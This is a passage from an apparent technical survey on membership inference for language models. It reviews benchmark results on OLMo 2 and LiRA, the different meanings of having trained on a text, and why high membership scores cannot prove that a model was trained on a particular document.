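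They then looked for members that resembled these texts. A computer search started from a random selection of training texts and tried ten million swaps, keeping the number of texts equal and the total length nearly so. For each selection, it calculated a mismatch score:

mismatch = difference in word frequencies + (difference in average date + difference in spread of dates) / spread of the non-members' dates

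The score included dates only where they were available. The search mostly accepted swaps that lowered the score, but occasionally accepted one that raised it, to avoid getting stuck. For the academic papers, the search brought the average dates of the two groups to within a day of each other.

Matching the texts on quality required a different approach, because developers often keep only the best part of a source. For example, OLMo 2's web pages were the top 10% by an automatic quality score. Shi and colleagues took members from just above the cutoff and non-members from just below it. This makes the groups comparable, but the web results then describe only the lowest-scoring pages that the developers accepted.

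The blind bag-of-words classifier had an AUC within 0.02 of 0.50 on every collection, but it could miss a difference that the overlap filter may have introduced. The filter applied only to non-members, so the members may contain more stock passages that also occur elsewhere in the training data. That repetition would make the members easier for the model to predict and raise the scores a little.

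The team tested 18 methods on versions of OLMo 2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows results for nine of the 15 methods that need no labelled examples, averaged over the four models. DC-PDD corrects a token's probability for how common the token is in general, and PAC compares the text with copies in which some words are randomly swapped.

| Test | AUC, pretraining data | AUC, all stages | Members caught at 5% false positives, pretraining data | Members caught at 5% false positives, all stages |
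|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 0.59 | 0.68 | 13% | 28% |
| DC-PDD | 0.61 | 0.67 | 14% | 26% |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 10% | 26% |
| PAC | 0.60 | 0.66 | 15% | 21% |
| Loss | 0.56 | 0.65 | 9% | 25% |
| Neighbour comparison | 0.55 | 0.59 | 7% | 12% |
| Expectation maximization | 0.58 | 0.57 | 17% | 13% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 8% | 12% |
| ReCaLL | 0.53 | 0.46 | 7% | 8% |

The zlib ratio, a test from 2020, had the best overall AUC. On pretraining data, which makes up most of a model's training text, no test had an average AUC above 0.61. Using the loss as the test identified 9% of members in this data, not far above the 5% expected from guessing.

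The expectation-maximization test is a relative of ReCaLL that does not need known non-members. When used to detect pretraining data, it had an average AUC of 0.69 on academic papers and caught 39% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. Nearly all the other tests were close to chance on the same papers. But on web pages, code and web mathematics, the expectation-maximization test had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.56, and an auditor could not have known in advance that it would work on the academic papers.

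The best test also changed with the kind of text. PAC led on web pages and code, DC-PDD on web mathematics, and Min-K%++, one of the weakest overall, on instruction data. An auditor who tries them all and reports the highest score will therefore tend to overstate the signal, unless they choose the test using a separate set of texts.

Training a detector on labelled examples did not help much. The best of the three supervised methods was a classifier that combines several features of a text's token probabilities. When Shi and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of text, its AUC was 0.68, no better than zlib's. When they trained it on eight collections and tested it on the ninth, its AUC fell to 0.61 and it detected 14% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. The second test is closer to an outside audit, because an auditor rarely has confirmed members of the kind of text being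 audited.

The results are even worse for an auditor who sees only generated text. One method asks the model to complete a passage from a named dataset and compares the result with the real ending, and its average AUC was 0.49. Another samples many completions and checks whether they are suspiciously alike, and it averaged 0.52. A multiple-choice quiz similar to DE-COP scored 0.49, even though this version used the probabilities of the answer letters. DE-COP itself, the overlap test and SimMIA were not among the 18 methods, so their performance on these matched texts is unknown.

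The tests worked somewhat better on larger models. The average AUC of the methods that need no labels rose from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion. Results were similar beyond OLMo 2. Shi and colleagues ran the five best tests on three models from two other families that had trained on some of the same web text, and every AUC was between 0.51 and 0.64.

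### The exception: curated mathematics problems

The results on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, are stronger than the averages over all stages suggest. OLMo 2's developers used the training portion of GSM8K in mid-training and left out the test portion. The AUC of the zlib ratio on these problems was 0.76 for the smallest model, 0.89 at 7 billion parameters and 0.99 at both 13 and 32 billion. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it identified 97% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. The blind classifier scored 0.52, so the wording of the problems does not explain this.

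Two other sets gave similar results. Both come from the last part of post-training, when the model was trained on problems with checkable answers. Each text has a few worked examples followed by a problem from GSM8K or from MATH, a harder collection. The next table compares these sets with the other kinds of text by the average AUC of the eight most effective tests and the average number of times each member occurred in the training data.

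| Kind of text | Occurrences per member | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 9.0 | 0.62 |
| Academic papers | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Web pages on mathematics | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Python code | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| Java code | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K problems | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics questions on Stack Exchange | 6.0 | 0.61 |
| Programming questions on Stack Overflow | 6.0 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K problems with worked examples | 1.3 | 0.90 |
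| MATH problems with worked examples | 1.5 | 0.74 |

The three sets all consist of problems that people wrote or selected specifically for a dataset. Repetition does not explain the pattern of detection, since the web pages occurred nine times each and were far harder to detect than the MATH problems, which occurred 1.5 times. Subject matter does not explain it either, since ordinary web pages and forum posts about mathematics were no easier to detect than other text.

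Shi and colleagues establish this pattern but don't fully explain it, and the count of occurrences may miss some repetition. The GSM8K problems used in post-training come from the training split, which the model had already seen in mid-training without the worked examples in front. A count of exact text would treat the two versions as different.

ReCaLL's AUC on GSM8K was 0.10, far below chance, because the known non-members it places in front of a text acted as worked examples and made the members easier to predict instead of harder. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.90, but an auditor would have to know to do that. An auditor who followed the published instructions would have labelled most of the members as non-members.

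These problems also strongly affect the overall figures. Without the three curated sets, the eight best tests have an average AUC of 0.59, and mid-training and post-training data are about as hard to detect as pretraining data. The 0.68 for zlib is therefore too high an estimate for ordinary text, and too low for short, standardized problems in a recent large model.

The result also held for OLMo 3, a newer model family trained on the same GSM8K problems. The zlib ratio had an AUC of 0.98 at 7 billion parameters and 1.00 at 32 billion.

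### What a much stronger test can find

Weak results could mean that training leaves little trace in a model, or that these tests are bad at finding it. One way to tell which is to run LiRA, a test no outside auditor could afford. LiRA directly estimates a text's loss with and without that text in the model's training data.

The tester trains many reference models with the same design and the same kind of data as the audited model. Some have the text in their training data and some do not. This produces two sets of losses for the text. LiRA fits a bell curve to each set and then checks which curve better fits the loss from the audited model:

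LiRA(x) = height of the "trained with x" curve at the observed loss / height of the "trained without x" curve at the observed loss

A ratio above 1 points to membership, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the reference models trained on the ferry sentence have an average loss of 1.90 on it and the others average 2.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If the audited model's loss is 1.95, the ratio is 2.7. If training lowers the average only to 2.08, the same observed loss gives a ratio of 1.3, which is very weak evidence. LiRA corrects for how easy the text is, but it still depends on training having changed the loss.

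Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied LiRA to language models at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web text. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of texts and trained every model on a random half of it. Each text was a member for about half of the models and a non-member for the rest, which rules out a distribution shift between members and non-members.

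Most of the experiments used 128 reference models for each audited model. Doubling that to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. In the main experiment, each model made one pass over a training set of 20 tokens per parameter.

LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model. It was 0.592 for the smallest model, peaked at 0.699 at 85 million parameters, dropped to 0.547 at 489 million, and was 0.553 for the largest. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every size and have no firm explanation for the drops.

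A second pass over the training data clearly raised LiRA's AUC. A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full training set. Training the same design for two passes on half as much data, which kept the total amount of training unchanged, raised the AUC to 0.744. In another experiment, ten passes raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. However, the extra passes did not help at very low false positive rates, where later passes sometimes gave worse results than earlier ones, so an auditor could not identify more members with near certainty.

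Even LiRA's most confident predictions were often wrong. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members of the training set of a 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were members. Half of the texts in the pool were members, so picking 1,000 at random would have found about 500.

The decisions on individual texts were also unstable. The team trained models repeatedly, changing the random order of the training data. For many members, LiRA had close to a one-half chance of recognizing them, depending on the training run. The version published at NeurIPS, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), reports as one of its main findings that many decisions cannot be statistically distinguished from a coin flip, even when the AUC is better than chance. A respectable AUC is therefore weak evidence that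 the decision on a particular document would stay the same after retraining.

### How far this limits cheaper tests

Hayes and colleagues present their results as an upper bound on what weaker tests can achieve. This is sensible because LiRA's user knows the model's design, has data from the same source and can train hundreds of copies. A test that only reads a few probabilities should not do better on the same model and texts.

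But this bound was found by experiment on one kind of model, and the numbers do not carry over to others. On OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, the zlib ratio had an AUC of 0.59 on web pages, above the 0.553 that LiRA reached on a model of similar size. The two results are compatible because the OLMo 2 pages occurred several times in the training data and the two studies used different texts. The OLMo 2 result is still a reason not to treat 0.7 as a ceiling for all models, and the GSM8K result is a stronger one.

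The LiRA experiments were also limited to models of up to about 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest version of OLMo 2 has. The AUC rose and fell irregularly as the models grew, so it cannot be extrapolated to larger ones. But when Hayes and colleagues kept the training set fixed at about 8.3 million texts and increased only the size of the model, LiRA identified steadily more members. Whether membership is easier to infer for a larger commercial model therefore depends on how much its developer also increased the training data, which outsiders usually do not know.

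LiRA may also not be the best possible test, because it reduces each model's response to a single number, the loss, and assumes that the losses follow a bell curve. A method that used the individual token probabilities well might detect more signal. The results are still strong evidence that low-compute tests perform poorly on ordinary web text mainly because there is little signal to detect, and that better scoring formulas alone will not make them reliable.

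### Why ordinary training leaves a weak trace

One reason is the amount of training data. Duan and colleagues tested copies of the Pythia models saved during training, each time using members from the most recent 100 steps so that the model had seen them all about equally recently. The AUC began near chance, rose within a few thousand steps and then gradually declined as the models saw more text. Their explanation is that a model fits particular texts closely when it has seen little data relative to its size, and that with more data it learns patterns that apply equally well to unseen text.

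Training on less data does not always produce more signal. Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models for one pass over sets of 50,000 to 10 million texts. The AUC was highest, at 0.753, with about 1 million texts, and fell below 0.7 for both very small and very large sets. A model that has barely trained may not have learned enough about any text to reveal that it was in the training set, which would also fit the slow start in Pythia.

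Membership is easier to detect when a model has trained on a text more than once. Duan and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on C4 for different numbers of passes, and found that the AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes. They also found less signal in the Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. Developers who remove duplicates and train on most of their data about once therefore make membership harder to detect, whether or not they intend to.

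Models also lose some of what they learned early in training. In the LiRA experiments, texts from late in training were easier to identify than texts from the beginning, and longer texts tended to be easier than shorter ones. Duan and colleagues also found noticeably higher AUCs for recently seen members. But recency alone does not always make data easier to detect. OLMo 2 was trained on its mid-training and post-training data last, and outside the curated mathematics sets that data was hardly easier to detect than the pretraining data.

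Overlap between texts also makes members and non-members harder to tell apart. A held-back document may quote a speech, reuse a licence or repeat a standard phrase that also appears in the training data, and the model will assign those passages a higher probability. On average, about 40% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-back arXiv and PubMed papers also occurred in its training set. Duan and colleagues obtained higher AUCs after removing the non-members with the most overlap, but this filter also made the remaining non-members unusual, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from detecting membership.

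OLMo-DETECT offers better evidence on this point. Its non-members share only about 5% of their 13-token runs with the training data, but AUCs on pretraining data are still around 0.6 or lower, so long shared passages are unlikely to be the main reason for the weak signal. Shorter shared phrases and common subjects may still weaken it, and no filter could remove those without leaving very strange texts.

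### Reading the higher figures for newer tests

Papers on new methods still report much better results than these, and the first thing to check is whether the test texts were matched. Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.84 on WikiMIA but averaged 0.56 on OLMo-DETECT, and ReCaLL fell from 0.86 to 0.46. The two tests used different models as well as different texts, so matching may not explain the whole drop.

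The expectation-maximization test allows a cleaner comparison, because the models and non-members were the same in both cases. On web pages about mathematics, its average AUC was 0.55 with matched texts and about 0.97 on the shifted version. The second result alone would suggest that the problem was nearly solved.

There is some reason to be cautious about Gap-K% and Energy Transfer Detection, two methods from 2026 that are not among the 18. Like Min-K%++, they adjust each token's score using the probabilities of other possible tokens, and on matched texts that adjustment made Min-K%++ considerably worse than plain Min-K%. The new adjustments are different and may work better, but that still has to be tested.

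Other researchers have kept the reference models and tried to use them more efficiently. *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026) starts from RMIA, which can work with only one or two reference models. RMIA divides the suspect text's probability under the audited model by its average probability under the reference models. It then computes the same ratio for a large set of comparison texts and counts how many of those ratios the suspect text's ratio exceeds by a chosen margin.

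Their version, InfoRMIA, replaces that count with a continuous score:

InfoRMIA(x) = log [probability of x under the audited model / average probability of x under the reference models] + D

D measures how differently the audited model and the reference models treat the comparison texts. For a given audited model and set of comparison texts, D is the same for every tested text, so it does not affect the ranking. Without D, the score is close to the older reference score. The improvement over RMIA comes from using the exact ratio instead of a count, whose resolution is limited by the size of the comparison set.

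Tao and Shokri report that InfoRMIA consistently beats RMIA on tables, images and text. But Hayes and colleagues found LiRA more effective than RMIA on their pretrained models, so beating RMIA does not show that InfoRMIA would overcome the limits found with LiRA.

InfoRMIA can also score each token separately by comparing it with the rest of the vocabulary. Tao and Shokri used this on GPT-2 models fine-tuned on texts containing marked private details. In the texts with the highest overall scores, most of the memorized words were not private, so a high score for a whole text was a poor guide to whether the model had retained the private details. Fine-tuning uses a small set of texts at the end of training, which makes those texts easier to detect than documents a model saw once among billions of others.

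## What it means to say a model was trained on a text

Researchers have had to decide what counts as a text being in the training data. In OLMo-DETECT, a text could count as a non-member even if almost 20% of its 13-token runs were in the training data. The definition matters even more in an audit, because a developer that trained on a text in one sense can truthfully deny having done so in another.

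People use "trained on a text" in at least four senses. The table shows how each applies to the sentence "The ferry to Stornoway leaves at seven on winter mornings".

| Meaning | Training data that would count |
|---|---|
| The exact string was in the data | The sentence itself |
| Most of its word sequences were | "The ferry to Stornoway leaves at seven on Sundays" in one document and "The boat to Stornoway leaves at seven on winter mornings" in another |
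| A near-duplicate was | "The ferry to Stornoway leaves at eight on winter mornings" |
| The same content was, in other words | "In winter the morning boat for Stornoway sails at 7" |

Someone worried about copying would care more about the near-duplicate, which keeps nine of the ten words but gives the wrong time. The rewording would matter more to someone worried about a leaked timetable, because it gives the right time even though it shares few of the same words.

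Most membership tests are designed to detect whether an exact string was in the training data. Ke and colleagues (2026) still define a member that way, although they call exact membership "a blurred target" because natural language is so repetitive.

### Counting shared word sequences

A run of n consecutive words or tokens is called an n-gram. Duan and colleagues measure how much of a text of m words also occurs in the training data by the share of its n-grams found there:

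overlap(x) = (number of n-grams of x found in at least one training document) / (m − n + 1)

The ferry sentence has ten words, so it has four seven-word sequences. The document about Sundays contains the first two and the document about the boat contains the last two, so the overlap is 100% even though neither document contains the sentence. The near-duplicate gives an overlap of 0%, because all four sequences include the word "seven". In a 200-word passage, by contrast, one changed word breaks at most seven of the 194 sequences, so the overlap is still at least 96%.

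On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-back Wikipedia texts also appear in its training data, compared with 62.3% for legal texts and 76.9% for GitHub code. (Duan and colleagues also give 39.3% for Wikipedia.) A typical held-back code file is therefore a non-member if the exact file has to be in the training data, but a member if it is enough for most of its word sequences to be there. This overlap is one suspected cause of the low AUCs on matched texts.

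*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) lists several rules that developers have used to check their training data for benchmark questions. For PaLM, Google excluded questions if at least 70% of their 8-grams appeared in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta excluded questions if more than 20% of their tokens were in 10-grams that also appeared in the training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched the training data for any of three random 50-character pieces of each question. The same question could pass one of these checks and fail another, so a developer's statement that a benchmark was absent from the training data means little unless the developer also states the rule used.

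### Edited members and lookalikes

An auditor's copy of a document may differ slightly from the one the developer used. To see how much this matters, Duan and colleagues took members from Wikipedia and arXiv and replaced either 1, 10 or 25 tokens with random ones, or 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. They then applied thresholds that wrongly flagged 1%, 5% or 10% of ordinary non-members.

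The loss test flagged none of the copies with random tokens, even when only one token had changed. When similar words were substituted instead, it flagged 0.8% of the arXiv copies and 0.5% of the Wikipedia copies at the 5% threshold. The reference score flagged 1.9% and 3.0%. All four figures are below 5%, so both tests flagged these edited members less often than texts that had never been in the data.

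The ferry sentence shows how this can happen. Training lowered its loss from 2.07 to 1.61. If a random word with a probability of 0.00001 replaces "seven" and the other probabilities stay the same, the loss rises to 2.53, above its level before training. One odd word should matter much less in a longer text, so the strong effect of a single token in excerpts of up to 200 words is surprising. The result for similar words is more relevant to an audit, since real copies of a document are more likely to differ by a similar word than by a random one.

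Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found the opposite error in image classifiers. They imagine a trial in which an auditor presents images that a test has flagged as members. The developer responds with similar images that everyone agrees were not in the training data, and shows that the test often flags those too. To find these images, Rezaei and Liu searched another public collection for images of the same class that the model represented internally in nearly the same way.

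For one classifier, LiRA's false positive rate was 0.011% on the auditor's data and 1.1% on the lookalikes. LiRA still rejected most of the lookalikes, but an auditor who told the court that the error rate was one in 9,000 would greatly understate it for the images most likely to be confused with the evidence. Rezaei and Liu compare this to DNA evidence, where analysts calculate the chance of a false match within the relevant population group. They conclude that the tests are better at detecting that a model has memorized a group of similar images than at identifying which images in the group it trained on.

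These findings are compatible because the two studies measure closeness differently. Duan and colleagues' copies are close to the originals in wording, but the model assigns low probability to some of the new words, so its response changes. Rezaei and Liu chose images to which the model responds in almost the same way, so a test has little basis for telling them apart. The score depends on the model's response, which can differ from what a person would consider similar. The image classifier had also fitted its training data very closely, with 98% accuracy on training images and 75% on unseen ones, so training left a much stronger trace that could extend to similar images than it does in most language models.

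Which of these results are errors depends on whether the auditor is asking about the exact item or its content. For the exact item, the tests correctly rejected the edited texts but wrongly accepted the lookalikes. For the content, the mistake was rejecting the edited texts.

### Completing a text that was not in the data

When a model continues a long passage word for word, this suggests that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting such passages and retraining the models.

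Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed about 152,000 documents this way. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of the passages.

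Next they tried a much broader definition, under which a text is a member if it shares one n-gram, a run of n tokens, with the training data. They set n to five and deleted every stretch of training text that shared a five-token run with any of the passages. This removed about 31% of the training data, and the new model still completed about 1% of the passages. No value of n works well for every text, because a large n misses near-duplicates and a small n catches ordinary phrases.

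Liu and colleagues took a random selection of the passages that the new models could still complete, searched the original data for them, and found near-duplicates of every one. Many came from templates. For example, a genealogy site repeats the question "Where did the English Ragsdale family come from?" for thousands of other surnames. Under the strictest filter, most of the remaining passages were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model produced a distinctive passage without similar text or an obvious pattern to draw on.

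An exact completion of long, unusual prose is still good evidence that the passage or something very close to it was in the training data. It is weaker evidence about which document the passage came from. The 40% figure applies only to passages that a model had already memorized, which are not typical of its training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model, reports that many of the memorized passages were software licences and other standard text.

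Completion therefore counts as extraction only if the text is also confirmed to have been in the training data. Liu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on disguised versions of a text can make it reproduce the original, even though the data contains no long run of the original's tokens. A developer could exploit this to pass an n-gram check.

### How much a near-duplicate counts

Shilov and colleagues measured how much near-duplicates add to memorization. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens, inserted a random half of them into a collection of books, and trained existing models further on that collection. Each inserted passage appeared once in its original form and nine times with changes. They compared the AUC of membership tests on the original passages with the AUC after training on exact copies only. If nine altered copies had the same effect as 5.4 additional exact copies,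 each altered copy would count as 0.60 of an exact one.

| Altered copies | Share of an exact copy's effect |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| 15 of 100 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Paraphrases written by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Copies of a passage with fifteen random tokens had more effect than paraphrases that preserved its meaning, even though the random tokens badly damaged that meaning. The most effective paraphrases also shared the most wording with the original. Shilov and colleagues infer that this kind of memorization depends mostly on shared tokens and only slightly on shared meaning. However, they used small models and added the passages in a short final stage of training, and they caution that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

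This does not conflict with the experiment on edited members. Duan and colleagues scored edited copies of texts whose originals were in the model's training data, so the edits raised the loss. Shilov and colleagues scored the originals after training a model on both the originals and edited copies.

Near-duplicates are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. For passages with about 1,000 exact copies, they estimated another 4,000 copies similar enough to each count as at least 0.6 of an exact copy. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes with almost the same template. The researchers chose passages that were already frequent, so most text will have far fewer near-duplicates.

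Membership tests also become weaker when the developer trains on paraphrases of a text instead of the text itself, as Ertan, Böge and colleagues found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026).

### Which meaning an auditor needs

Liu and colleagues argue that the definition of membership should fit the concern behind the audit. Whether a model counts as trained on a text can depend on the definition used.

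Suppose a developer trained a model on a French translation of an English benchmark question, along with its answer. The training data doesn't contain the English text, its word sequences, or a near-duplicate. The model may still have learned the answer, so the benchmark's maker needs to know whether the data included the same content in any wording or language. A membership inference test on the English version is unlikely to reveal this if memorization depends mostly on shared tokens.

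Training on reworded benchmark questions can raise a model's scores considerably. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes fine-tuning Olmo 3 and two other open models on data that included reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The reworded questions made up four in 10,000 items, the researchers' estimate of how often such duplicates occur naturally. Scores on held-out MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. An auditor who checked only whether the held-out questions were in the training data would miss the cause.

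The limits of contamination are harder to define. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) proposes counting as contamination any closely related information that is enough to point the model to the correct answer. Taken literally, that could include a textbook that teaches the method being tested, even though students are supposed to learn that way. A more workable definition would cover only material that gives away the answer to the particular question, including solutions that people post online after the benchmark is published.

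Suppose the same password appears in a configuration file and in an email, and the developer trained only on the email. A membership test could correctly classify the configuration file as a non-member even though the model could output the password. Conversely, a test could classify a file as a member even though the developer blanked out its password before training. In a 300-word file, blanking out the password would leave about 98% of the seven-word sequences intact.

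An auditor checking for a password needs to test for that exact string, not for the whole file that contains it. A near-duplicate does not count, because a password with one wrong character is usually useless. Other secrets are facts that people can express in many ways. Duan and colleagues give the example of "Product launch in Q2, 2025", which reveals the same information as "Q2 2025 release". For a launch date or a medical diagnosis, the auditor needs to test for the fact itself, however it is worded.

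If several textbooks describe the same hazardous procedure, a developer can remove one of them and truthfully say that it did not train on that book. A perfect membership test would confirm this, but the model could still have learned the procedure from the others. A safety auditor therefore needs to ask whether the same content was anywhere in the training data. Even checking every document separately may not be enough, because one book may describe the materials and another the conditions. Finding that a book was in the data also does not show that the procedure was, since the developer may have removed the dangerous chapter.

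## Why a high score is not proof of training

An auditor who has decided what counts as training on a text still has to show that a high score came from that training. Suppose a publisher finds that a model has an unusually low loss on one of its articles and accuses the developer of training on it. The developer can answer that the model would have had the same loss without that training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no membership test, including any better one invented later, lets the publisher refute this answer.

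### The argument, premise by premise

1. An accusation is convincing only if the evidence would be unlikely had the developer not used the text. The accuser therefore has to show that the test has a low false positive rate.
2. The rate that matters concerns this text and this developer. It is how often the developer's training process, run without the text, would still produce a model that gives the text such a high score.
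3. An outsider sees only the one model that the developer released. They don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and they couldn't afford to train large models even if they did.
4. The outsider therefore cannot calculate this rate or estimate it by experiment, so a high score is not proof.

In the second premise, Zhang and colleagues hold the text fixed and ask for how many models a membership test would flag it. Papers on these tests normally count how many non-members the test flags for a single model.

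The null hypothesis is the assumption that the accuser hopes to reject, in this case that the model did not train on the text. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is too vague to test, because it covers every conceivable training set that lacks the text. They make it precise with a thought experiment. The developer collects a dataset D that contains the text x, then tosses a coin. On heads, the developer removes x, which leaves D₀. On tails, x stays in, and the dataset is D₁. The coin stands for ordinary accidents, such as a crawler error or a copyright filter that happens to catch the page. The two hypotheses are:

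H₀: the developer trained the model on D₀, without x

H₁: the developer trained the model on D₁, with x

If T(f, x) is the score that a test gives x under model f, and S is the range of scores that leads to an accusation, then:

false positive rate = probability that T(f, x) falls in S, when f comes from training on D₀

The probability covers everything that varies between training runs, such as the order of the data, while x stays the same.

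An extreme example from Zhang and colleagues shows how far the false positive rate on one text can be from the usual rate. Suppose that half of the models trained without a certain article would have a loss of 0 on it and half would have a loss of 1, while all of them would have a loss of 1 on every other non-member. If the publisher flags any text with a loss below 0.5, the false positive rate is 50% on the article and zero on the other non-members. Real models are unlikely to be this erratic, but LiRA's decisions on individual texts did change from one training run to the next.

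Researchers can measure the false positive rate directly when they control the training. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* reports an experiment with 128 models, each trained on a random half of 16.8 million texts, so about 64 models had not seen any given text. That is too few for a strict test, because the lowest nonzero rate observable for one text is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. Checking a rate of 1% would take several hundred models, each as expensive to train as the one under audit.

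### A case where the rate is known

Zhang and colleagues also describe a test that requires no retraining. A publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it. After the model is released, the publisher computes the model's loss on every number that could have appeared there and ranks the real one among them.

Let N be the number of candidates. The publisher draws one of them, with equal chances for all, and the model does not depend on which one it drew. The rank of a candidate is the number of candidates, including itself, whose loss is as low or lower. The publisher makes an accusation if the rank of the drawn candidate is k or less. Then:

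false positive rate ≤ k / N

For any given model, at most k candidates can have a rank of k or less. If more did, the one among them with the highest loss would have more than k candidates at or below it, so its rank would exceed k. Every candidate was equally likely to be drawn, and the draw had no influence on the model, so the chance of drawing a candidate with a rank of k or less is at most k/N. This bound holds for every model that the training could have produced, so it also holds for the average over all of them.

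Suppose the publisher drew 456-844-200 and its loss is among the 1,000 lowest out of a billion. The false positive rate is then at most one in a million. If a billion queries are too many, the publisher can draw 999 other numbers at random. If the original number has the lowest loss of the 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%. The model may still give some number a low loss for no reason, but the publisher is very unlikely to have drawn that number.

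The bound requires no knowledge of the model's size, training data or design, but it does require a random draw, and nobody draws an ordinary article from a list of equally likely articles. Owners can meet this requirement in future publications by planting random strings, called canaries. For text that is already online, researchers have tried to find other texts to use in place of the undrawn numbers.

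### Texts written after the cutoff

To estimate the test's false positive rate, auditors most often run it on text newer than the model and report the share of texts it flags.

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced the older pages in WikiMIA with Wikipedia text that the makers of the Pile had held back, so that the Pythia models had trained on neither group. Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7, as if the held-back texts were members.

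An auditor can run a blind baseline, which tries to tell the suspect texts from the comparison texts without using the model, and discard any comparison set that the baseline can separate this way. This removes the worst cases, but even perfectly matched texts would give only an average false positive rate over many texts. That rate applies to the suspect text if the auditor picked it at random from the same pool. It is too low if the publisher searched its archive for the article with the most suspicious score, because such a search tends to find texts that happen to get unusual scores from the model.

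### Texts from either side of the cutoff

Meeus and colleagues borrowed a method from economics called regression discontinuity. An economist studying a welfare programme with an income limit can compare people just below the limit with people just above it, who should be alike in most other ways. Meeus and colleagues used the end date of a model's training data as the limit. For OpenLLaMA, an open model whose training data ends in February 2023, this gives the month-against-month comparison of arXiv papers described earlier.

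Their bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.534 on these papers, compared with 0.69 on an earlier arXiv set that covered a longer period. The membership tests also scored close to chance.

Zhang and colleagues object that this method can only test texts published shortly before the cutoff. It also needs a source that publishes steadily. More than 10,000 new papers appear on arXiv each month, but Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough new crime novels.

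The cutoff date may also be wrong for a particular source. Suppose OpenAI copied the *New York Times* website in 2022 for a model with an official cutoff of April 2023. An auditor who tested articles from March 2023 would be testing only non-members and would find nothing, even if the model had trained on decades of earlier articles. Conversely, OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some text from after the official date, so some of the supposed non-members may be members.

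Both dating errors make the two groups more alike, so they lead an auditor to miss training rather than falsely allege it. A clear positive result would therefore be harder to dismiss than one from WikiMIA, though it could still come from a sudden change in the texts, like the burst of papers mentioning GPT-4 in March 2023. Such a result is also unlikely, because the texts that models memorize best have usually had years to spread across the web.

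### Unpublished drafts

Maini and colleagues suggest comparing a published text with drafts that the author kept private. The drafts have the same author, subject and date, and the developer cannot have trained on them. If the author had been equally likely to publish any of the versions, the bound of k/N would apply.

Authors usually publish their most polished draft, and a model may assign it a higher probability than the unpublished drafts for that reason alone.

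A more serious problem, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data, but the model still learns about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites. It will therefore very probably have a lower loss on the published book than on a copy with "Leo Osborne" in place of every "Harry Potter". The rank test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the book.

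In this example the draw was random, but the model depends on the result, so the proof no longer works. To correct for this, the auditor would have to work out what the web would look like if Rowling had chosen the other name, including any effect on what parents call their children, and then retrain the model on that version.

How much this matters depends on how much other people wrote about the text, and nobody reviews or quotes most paragraphs of most books. Zhang and colleagues accept that drafts can work if the auditor chooses the text carefully. For instance, an author could write two equally good versions of a dull sentence and toss a coin to decide which to publish. But few authors will have done this before they had reason to suspect a developer.

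### Dataset inference

Maini and colleagues proposed drafts as part of a larger method. Dataset inference combines weak scores over many texts to test whether a developer used a whole collection, such as all the chapters of a book. An author gives a neutral arbiter a suspect set of published texts and a comparison set of unpublished ones. The arbiter, who needs probability access to the model, then takes four steps:

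1. Split each set into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in the A parts, and fit a weighted sum of these scores that best separates the suspect texts from the comparison texts.
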